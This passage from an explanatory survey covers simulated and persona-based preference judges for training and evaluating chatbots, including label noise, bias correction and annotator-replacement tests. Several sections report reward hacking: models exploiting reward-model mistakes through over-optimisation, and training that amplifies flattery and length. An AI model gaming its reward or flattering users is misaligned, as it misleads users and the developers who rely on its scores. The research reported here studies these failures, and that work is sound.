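The researchers used 13 simulated annotators instead of a single GPT-4 prompt because people are inconsistent. A crowd worker's label differed from the majority label 35% of the time, but a label from the single prompt differed from that prompt's own majority only 10% of the time. Using the 13 annotators raised this to 26%. For training, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which raised it to 43%.

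This variation affected training. With human labels, a model trained further against its reward model improved at first, but then people judged it to be getting worse as it exploited the reward model's mistakes. The noisy simulated labels reproduced this decline, known as *over-optimisation*. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a developer who relied on them would have trained for too long.

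To see whether the simulation could identify the best training method, the researchers compared the ranking of models trained and judged with simulated labels to the ranking when human labels were used for both. The rank correlation was 0.98, but this included models they had not trained themselves, some of which were far better or worse than the rest. Without those models, it was 0.94. The published win rates show that the two rankings of the remaining six models differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair.

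In a further test, people judged models trained on simulated labels. The win rates below are against an older OpenAI model, and the three models were all trained with the same reinforcement learning method.

| Source of the preference labels | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with random flips | 43% |

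The noisy labels were good for comparing training methods in simulation but useless for training the final model. Cleaner labels produced a better final model, though not as good as human labels did, and gave misleading results when used to compare methods. Dubois and colleagues intended developers to choose a method in simulation and then train on human labels.

### Training sets built from personas

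PERSONA contains 317,200 pairs of answers for 1,586 personas. Castricato and colleagues built the personas from US census records and added personality traits, values and quirks. They selected 3,868 questions from the PRISM dataset that were likely to divide opinion. The labels rest on the assumption that each persona always prefers the answer rewritten for it.

To validate their personas, Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people and had each imitate one of 20 personas while choosing between answers. GPT-4's agreement with these people was substantial, with kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the participants were outsiders imitating a persona, this shows that people and GPT-4 read a profile in similar ways. The personas are invented, so there were no target people to ask. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match real human preferences.

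Other training sets make the same assumption. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) built 10,000 training pairs by having GPT-4o-mini answer with and without a persona and marking the answer written with the persona as preferred. *PersRM-R1* (2025) starts with samples of a user's text, then has a language model write one answer close to the traits shown in the samples and one far from them. A reward model can do well on such pairs just by detecting signs of the profile. It may then give high scores to answers that force in a user's hobbies, a fault that Li, Zhong and Kamalloo found in their trained models.

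In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated more than a million labels. They had the judge compare each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and dropped any pair on which its choice changed. If a persona gave no reason to prefer either answer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the same choice in future.

This made the labels much more consistent. Their average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to a judge going from giving its usual label 66% of the time to 97%. Consistency helps in training because a model can't learn to infer someone's taste from contradictory choices. But GPT-4o made up the added details, so the consistency doesn't show that real people with those backgrounds would choose the same way.

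### What random errors do

Random label flips shrink the more popular answer's lead, as weak but unbiased guesses do. If 80% of correct labels prefer answer A to answer B and a quarter of all labels flip, only 65% of the recorded labels prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A still gets the higher reward, but the gap between the two answers' rewards shrinks from ln(80/20), or 1.39, to ln(65/35), or 0.62.

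Training needs more labels when some of them are flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) shows that even when a training method corrects for a known rate of flips, they multiply the error by about 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of labels flipped. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the error doubles. Since this error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the developer would need about four times as many to compensate.

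Experiments suggest that moderate label noise does limited damage. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained directly on labels won 83.0% of comparisons on a planning task when 10% of the labels were flipped, 81.5% at 20% and 79.6% at 30%. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that increasing label noise did not reduce reward models' accuracy at first, but did affect their confidence.

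Smaller gaps between rewards can still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives a chatbot's answers nearly the same score, the chatbot improves slowly, even when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Noise can also do harm when the number of labels is fixed, as in AlpacaFarm, where training on noisy labels did not improve the model.

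### What a consistent leaning does

More labels do not correct a consistent leaning, and training can make it much stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why. In the idealised version of reward-based training, the chance that the chatbot gives an answer is proportional to

its original chance × exp(β × reward),

where β is how strongly the developer optimises for reward. Any quality that raises the reward therefore becomes more common, and a larger β can multiply a small advantage many times over.

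A chatbot might flatter the user in 20% of its answers. If the simulated judge picks a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(60/40), so training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 to the power β. The chatbot would then flatter in 27% of its answers if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10.

Actual leanings can be larger than the one in this example. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one quality at a time. Language model judges preferred the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If the judge in the example preferred the more flattering answer 80% of the time, the chatbot would flatter in half its answers even with β at 1.

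In AlpacaFarm, both crowd workers and simulated annotators preferred longer answers. Picking the highest-reward answer out of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters.

A stereotype in the labels can also carry over into the trained model, but it affects only the users it concerns. If a persona judge favours religious advice when a user's profile says they are Catholic, a personalised chatbot trained on its labels may bring up prayer when a Catholic nurse asks how to talk to her manager. Users whose profiles don't mention religion would never see the problem, and the average score across all users might barely change.

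Developers often check labels by measuring how well annotators agree, but this misses any bias the annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about human annotators who work under the same conditions. The same problem applies at least as strongly to a thousand personas played by one language model.

Developers can train against a bias they know about. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs with the exaggerated version labeled as worse. This reduced how often reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

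### Tests with real people

The most direct test would be to simulate particular people's labels, train a model on those labels, and ask the same people to judge the model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest studies train models on labels from simulated users and test them with other people.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversation with different simulated users. Separate language models scored the conversations, so the labels didn't come from the simulated users. One simulated user was an ordinary chatbot told to act as a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had written to chatbots. Then 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two of the assistants.

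The assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when tested with that same simulated user. With real people, it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, about a tie. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1%. A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulated user would have overestimated how much the training helped real users.

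Telling the role-playing model to behave in varied ways, such as being impatient, produced an assistant that scored higher on a separate automatic test. Using a larger role-playing model did not reliably help, but a larger simulator did help when it had been trained on real messages.

Two studies of personalisation had better results with real people, and both collected some choices from each person. Singh and colleagues trained a model on simulated preferences, then gave it a few choices from each of 50 people. These people preferred its answers to the starting model's 68.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for simulated users, so the simulation was right that the answers had improved but overestimated by how much.

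Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, divide the work differently between simulated and real users. They assume that everyone's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the same few scores:

reward for person i = λᵢ₁ × score 1 + λᵢ₂ × score 2 + …

The scores come from simulated users, each with two traits, such as a preference for short answers. The weights λ come from the real person's choices. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 choices to set their weights, then compared personalised answers with GPT-4o's ordinary ones. They preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

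Neither study shows how much of the benefit came from personalisation. In Singh and colleagues' simulated tests, a model that apparently had the same kind of training but was given no examples from the user still won 72.4% of the time. The real participants never compared the personalised model with this unpersonalised one. PRISM-X made such a comparison with real people and found that most of the gain came from learning what people like in general.

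Simulated judges and real people can also reach opposite verdicts. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, a language model judge chose answers that followed PRISM participants' written instructions for chatbots over generic answers 61.9% of the time. Real PRISM participants preferred a generic model to one with a description of them in its prompt, although that comparison used different models and prompts.

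Even real users can make a model look better than it is. In *UserRL* (2025), agents trained with a simulated user tended to do better with five computer science students than with a simulated one, partly because the students sometimes gave the agents hints.

### When simulated labels are worth using

The simplest argument for simulated labels is that they cost less. Dubois and colleagues paid crowd workers $3,000 to label 10,000 pairs, which their simulated annotators could have done for about $60. A developer can therefore try many training methods before paying for human labels. Suh and colleagues add that simulation avoids exposing people to an unfinished and possibly unsafe model.

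Simulation can also fill gaps in human data. PRISM's participants wrote their own questions, so the dataset doesn't show how different people would judge the same pair of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues needed that information, so they added simulated labels from 50 users for each question.

PERSONA matches personas to questions at random, so even a rare group can have labels on a wide range of topics. But Castricato and colleagues warn that language models may be worse at simulating people from underrepresented groups. Simulated labels for a rare group are useful only if members of that group have checked a sample of them.

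Using an invented persona also protects privacy, because its labels don't reveal any real person's preferences. Building the judge from someone's interviews or messages would probably make it more accurate, but would remove that protection.

The evidence is most favourable when a model learns from simulated users how tastes can vary, then learns from a real person's choices where that person's tastes fall. This works only if the simulation includes the differences that matter to real people. The woman who wants to work fewer hours chose the script because she likes to have the words in front of her. If none of the simulated users cared about that, none of the shared scores is likely to measure it, and the model could not learn from her 15 choices why she liked the script.

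## Designing an evaluation that combines simulated and real judgements

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that gives advice about work and wants to know whether its users will prefer a new version. It has an untested persona judge and can afford to pay some real users, but not thousands. The company can use a moderate number of real judgements to test whether the persona judge works and, if it works only partly, to correct its averages.

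### The procedure

1. Write down the claim. The question of which version users prefer needs the ranking claim. If the company also wants to know whether the new version adapts to each user, it needs the individual claim. It should decide how accurate the judge has to be before anyone sees a result.
2. Draw target persons at random from the people whose preferences matter, in this case the chatbot's users. Crowd workers would show only how well the judge predicts crowd workers. The company can invite extra members of a small group, as long as it gives each of them less weight in the overall average.
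3. Have each person choose between pairs of answers to questions like the ones they normally ask, and repeat some of the pairs a week or two later. If people repeat about 80% of their choices, 250 repeats are enough to measure that figure to within 5 points.
4. Run the persona judge on the same pairs without showing it the people's choices. Run the same model again without the personal information.
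5. Compare the judge with that generic model, and with the majority answer and people's self-consistency.
6. Decide whether the judge should replace people or supplement them, or whether to drop it.

The comparison with the generic model needs more data than developers might expect. Suppose the persona judge is 5 points more accurate, and exactly one of the two is right on 30% of pairs. The company then needs about 940 judgements for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It needs more if each person judges several pairs, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. With m pairs per person and a correlation of ρ between results from the same person, the required total grows by a factor of

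1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, which raises the total to nearly 1,800.

Replacing people makes sense only if the judge meets the standard on people whose data was not used to build it. Hullman and colleagues argue that even then, agreement in one study cannot rule out systematic errors in the next, so they consider this approach suitable for exploring ideas but not for confirming them. They cite a large replication project in which simulations with language models produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human samples had shown none. A test set of only clear human preferences would not reveal this error, so the company should include pairs on which people split about evenly. It should also keep collecting a few human judgements after the switch.

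A biased judge can still supplement human judgements if its choices correlate with people's. If the generic model does as well as the judge with personas, the company can drop the personas to save money. If the purpose is to evaluate personalisation and the judge does no better than always choosing the majority answer, the company should drop the judge.

### Option order, model updates and uncertain cases

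The judge should see every pair in both orders. When its choice changes with the order, the company can count half a vote for each answer. Discarding those pairs would leave mostly the easy ones.

Results may depend on which model simulates the people. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, had several models play the same 50 people using an in-car assistant. In one task, the driver wanted to avoid tolls and add a stop for breakfast. When Claude Opus 5 played the drivers, the assistant satisfied that preference 36 percentage points less often if the driver volunteered it than if the driver waited for the assistant to ask. When Gemini 3.7 Flash played them, the assistant satisfied it 14 points more often if the driver volunteered it.

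The company should record the simulated judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, and rerun the judge on the human-judged pairs whenever any of these changes. This requires no new human answers. The company should keep the existing answers private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data, and replace them from time to time as users and their questions change.

Uncertain pairs should go to people, since a filter that keeps only the simulated judge's confident verdicts tends to keep pairs that anyone could judge. People still need to check some of the confident verdicts. If they judge every uncertain pair and a random tenth of the confident ones, each human judgement on a confident pair should count ten times in the average. When the target person is available, the company can ask them directly, which worked far better than guessing among couples.

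### Correcting a simulated average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that made the predictions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies it to simulated surveys. For an average, the formula is

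corrected average = average simulated judgement over many items + average of (human judgement − simulated judgement) over the human sample.

The second term measures the judge's bias on items where both answers exist, and adding it removes that bias from the first.

Suppose the persona judge prefers the new chatbot in 58% of 50,000 simulated judgements. Real users judge 1,400 other pairs, drawn at random from the same source, and prefer the new chatbot in 51% of them. The persona judge prefers it in 57% of those same pairs. The corrected win rate is 58 + (51 − 57), or 52%.

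*PPI++* (2023) points out that when the simulated judgements are inaccurate, this simple version can give wider intervals than the human data alone. To address this, the paper multiplies every simulated judgement by a weight, w, which can be less than 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the simulated judge is biased.

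With unlimited simulated items, the only remaining error comes from the human sample of size n. If human and simulated judgements have standard deviations σₕ and σₛ and correlate at r, the variance of the estimate is

(σₕ² − 2wrσₕσₛ + w²σₛ²) / n.

The variance is smallest when w = rσₕ/σₛ, where it equals σₕ²(1 − r²)/n. Human judgements alone would give a variance of σₕ²/n, so adding the simulation with this value of w multiplies the variance by 1 − r².

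In the example, the judge matches people's choices on 66% of pairs, which makes r about 0.32 and the best weight about 0.31.

| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 58.0% | ±0.4 points |
| People alone | 51.0% | ±2.6 points |
| Corrected, weight of 1 | 52.0% | ±3.1 points |
| Corrected, best weight | 51.3% | ±2.5 points |

The simulation alone makes the new version look like a clear winner. The corrected results are consistent with a tie.

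The company needs about 1,537 human judgements (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025²) to estimate a win rate near 50% to within 2.5 points using people alone. With the best weight, it needs about 1,400 if r is 0.3 and about 785 if r is 0.7. The next table applies when people choose each version half the time and the judge does too, which makes r equal to twice the judge's accuracy minus 1.

| Correlation (r) | Judge's accuracy | Human judgements, best weight | Human judgements, weight of 1 |
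|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 1,476 | 2,459 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1,399 | 2,152 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1,153 | 1,537 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 784 | 922 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 292 | 308 |

Current persona judges are near the top of this table. The correction would save about 7% of the human judgements at the accuracy o3 reached on PRISM when given the user's demographics, and about 6% at the accuracy it reached without any personal information. An ordinary judge with no persona would therefore provide most of this small benefit.

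The savings also shrink when the number of simulated items, N, is limited. The variance factor becomes 1 − r²N/(N + n), so ten simulated items for each human judgement give about 91% of the possible saving, and simulating more can add only the remaining 9%.

The correction works only if the human sample and the simulated items come from the same population. If the company tests the judge on young office workers and then simulates all its users, it will correct for the wrong bias. The company also has to exclude from the human sample any answers it used to train or prompt the judge, because the judge would look more accurate on those than it is elsewhere.

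### Why the correction cannot repair individual predictions

In the example, the judge's 6-point bias is the net result of many more errors. These are the results for every 100 human judgements.

| | Person preferred the new version | Person preferred the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted new | 37 | 20 |
| Judge predicted old | 14 | 29 |

The judge is wrong in 34 cases, 20 in one direction and 14 in the other, so its average is 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 points gives the right average, 51%, but doesn't fix the 34 wrong predictions or show which ones they are. A company that wants to know what one user prefers needs a more accurate judge or that user's own answer.

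### Testing whether a model can take an annotator's place

Some labels are meant to record shared opinion, such as whether a summary is coherent. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model can replace people in assigning such labels. The test requires at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more with the others. Suppose the researcher sets aside Ann, who prefers answer B, while Bob and Cara prefer A. A model that chose A beats Ann on this item. If she and the model had made the same choice, the item would be a tie and count for both. To compare them overall, the researcher subtracts an allowance from Ann's share of wins and ties, to reflect how much cheaper the model is. The model beats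 Ann if its own share is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, in which people choose between two chatbot conversations. Of the ten, that task is the closest to what a persona judge does.

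Passing the test doesn't show that a persona judge can predict an individual's judgements. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge that always gives the majority vote gets a perfect score on their measure of how often a judge does at least as well as an annotator. To show that it can predict individuals, a persona judge has to do so better than the majority vote does. The test can also be too easy when the labels are very uneven. In one dataset, annotators gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. Giving more weight to items with rarer labels reduces this problem.

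One variant of the test is more useful for persona judges. It takes a single expert's labels as correct and checks whether the model or a non-expert matches them better. A developer could use the target person's labels in place of the expert's and compare the persona judge with a spouse, a friend or a stranger who has read the same profile. This would show directly whether the model is a better stand-in for the target person than these people are.

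The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but in preference data each person often labels only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) instead draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures the change in agreement beyond chance. It repeats this on many random samples of the items. The model passes if we can be confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. In the main test of 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed.

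One of the datasets had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

They recommend the test only when agreement among people is at least 0.2 on a kappa-like scale. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs. The test is therefore least informative where tastes differ most, which is where a company has most reason to personalise. A model can also pass by following the larger of two groups while misrepresenting the smaller one, so Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately.

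### How many respondents a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, express how accurately a model represents a population as a number of people. They start with questions that real people have already answered, and build a confidence interval for each from k simulated answers. When k is small, the intervals are wide and usually contain the real average. As k grows, they narrow around the model's average, which may be wrong. To get the number of people, they take the largest k at which the intervals still contain the real average as often as they should, and divide it by the factor they used to widen the intervals.

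On 385 American opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 real people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, the figure was around 20 people or fewer for all eight. A random sample of 58 people measures a percentage near 50% to within about 13 points, which is far too imprecise to compare two similar chatbots. A company with human results from many past comparisons could calculate the same figure for its own simulated judge, but the figure would apply only to new comparisons that resemble the old ones.

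*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) approaches the problem from the other direction, calculating how many simulated answers could stand in for a planned human sample:

simulated sample = human sample × variance ratio / (1 − |bias / effect|)².

In its example, a study needs 100 people in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.06. The simulated answers have 1.15 times the variance of real ones and a bias of 0.002, so the study would need 123 simulated answers per group instead. But measuring that bias took 500 paired responses, more than the 200 people the study needed. The method saves money only if the same calibration serves several studies. The required number of simulated answers also depends heavily on the bias estimate. If the bias were 0.03, each group would need 460, and if it were as large as the effect, no number would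 be enough.

### Two systems that still need real users

Two persona systems from 2026 produced detailed results without this kind of validation. Zhu and colleagues released one in November that covers 12 business cases. In one case, 400 simulated clients read an accounting firm's contract before and after changes to its payment and liability terms. The share willing to accept it rose by 28.5 percentage points when GPT-5.6-Sol played the clients (95% interval 24.1 to 32.9) and by 9.3 points when Claude Opus 5 played the same clients (6.4 to 12.1).

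At most one of those intervals can contain the effect on real clients. Zhu and colleagues state that their intervals cover variation within the simulation and do not measure how much the simulation differs from real behaviour.

Sometimes a problem is visible without human data. In a case about healthcare in India, all 212 simulated patients whose answers could be fully scored were classified as not taking their medication properly. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a reason to check the questionnaire and the simulation.

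The other system, released in August, connects simulated users to surveys, chatbots and websites. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 50 people for each application and rate it afterwards. Human evaluators found that the simulated users generally behaved consistently with their profiles, but Liu and colleagues leave the comparison with real users to future work.

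Companies can still use both systems to find things to test. Simulated salon and nail professionals gave a beauty chatbot low ratings because it didn't meet professional needs such as finding suppliers. Before changing the product, a company could ask a few dozen real professionals whether they have the same problem.

### What each use requires

| Use | Evidence required | Sign that it has failed |
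|---|---|---|
| Finding ideas and faults to investigate | A plan to test the promising ones with real people | Real users don't have the problems that the simulation found |
| Ranking models that differ clearly | The right order in several past comparisons with human results, including some near ties | The order changes with the judge model or the order of the options |
| Choosing between close versions | A random sample of human judgements and a corrected estimate | The simulated lead disappears after correction |
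| Estimating a group's opinion | Known errors on similar questions, checked for each subgroup | Real averages fall outside the stated intervals too often |
| Replacing one of several annotators of a shared label | A pass on an annotator test, with human agreement of at least 0.2 | A model that always gives the same label also passes |
| Evaluating personalisation | Target persons' own choices, and higher accuracy than both the majority answer and the generic model | The judge does no better with the right person's profile than with someone else's |
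| Labelling training data | A check on the direction of the labels' errors, and real users' verdicts on the trained model | The judge's scores rise while real users' ratings do not |
| Predicting the wishes of someone who can't answer | Accuracy on similar people who can answer, including those with unusual wishes | The prediction stays the same when the personal records are removed |
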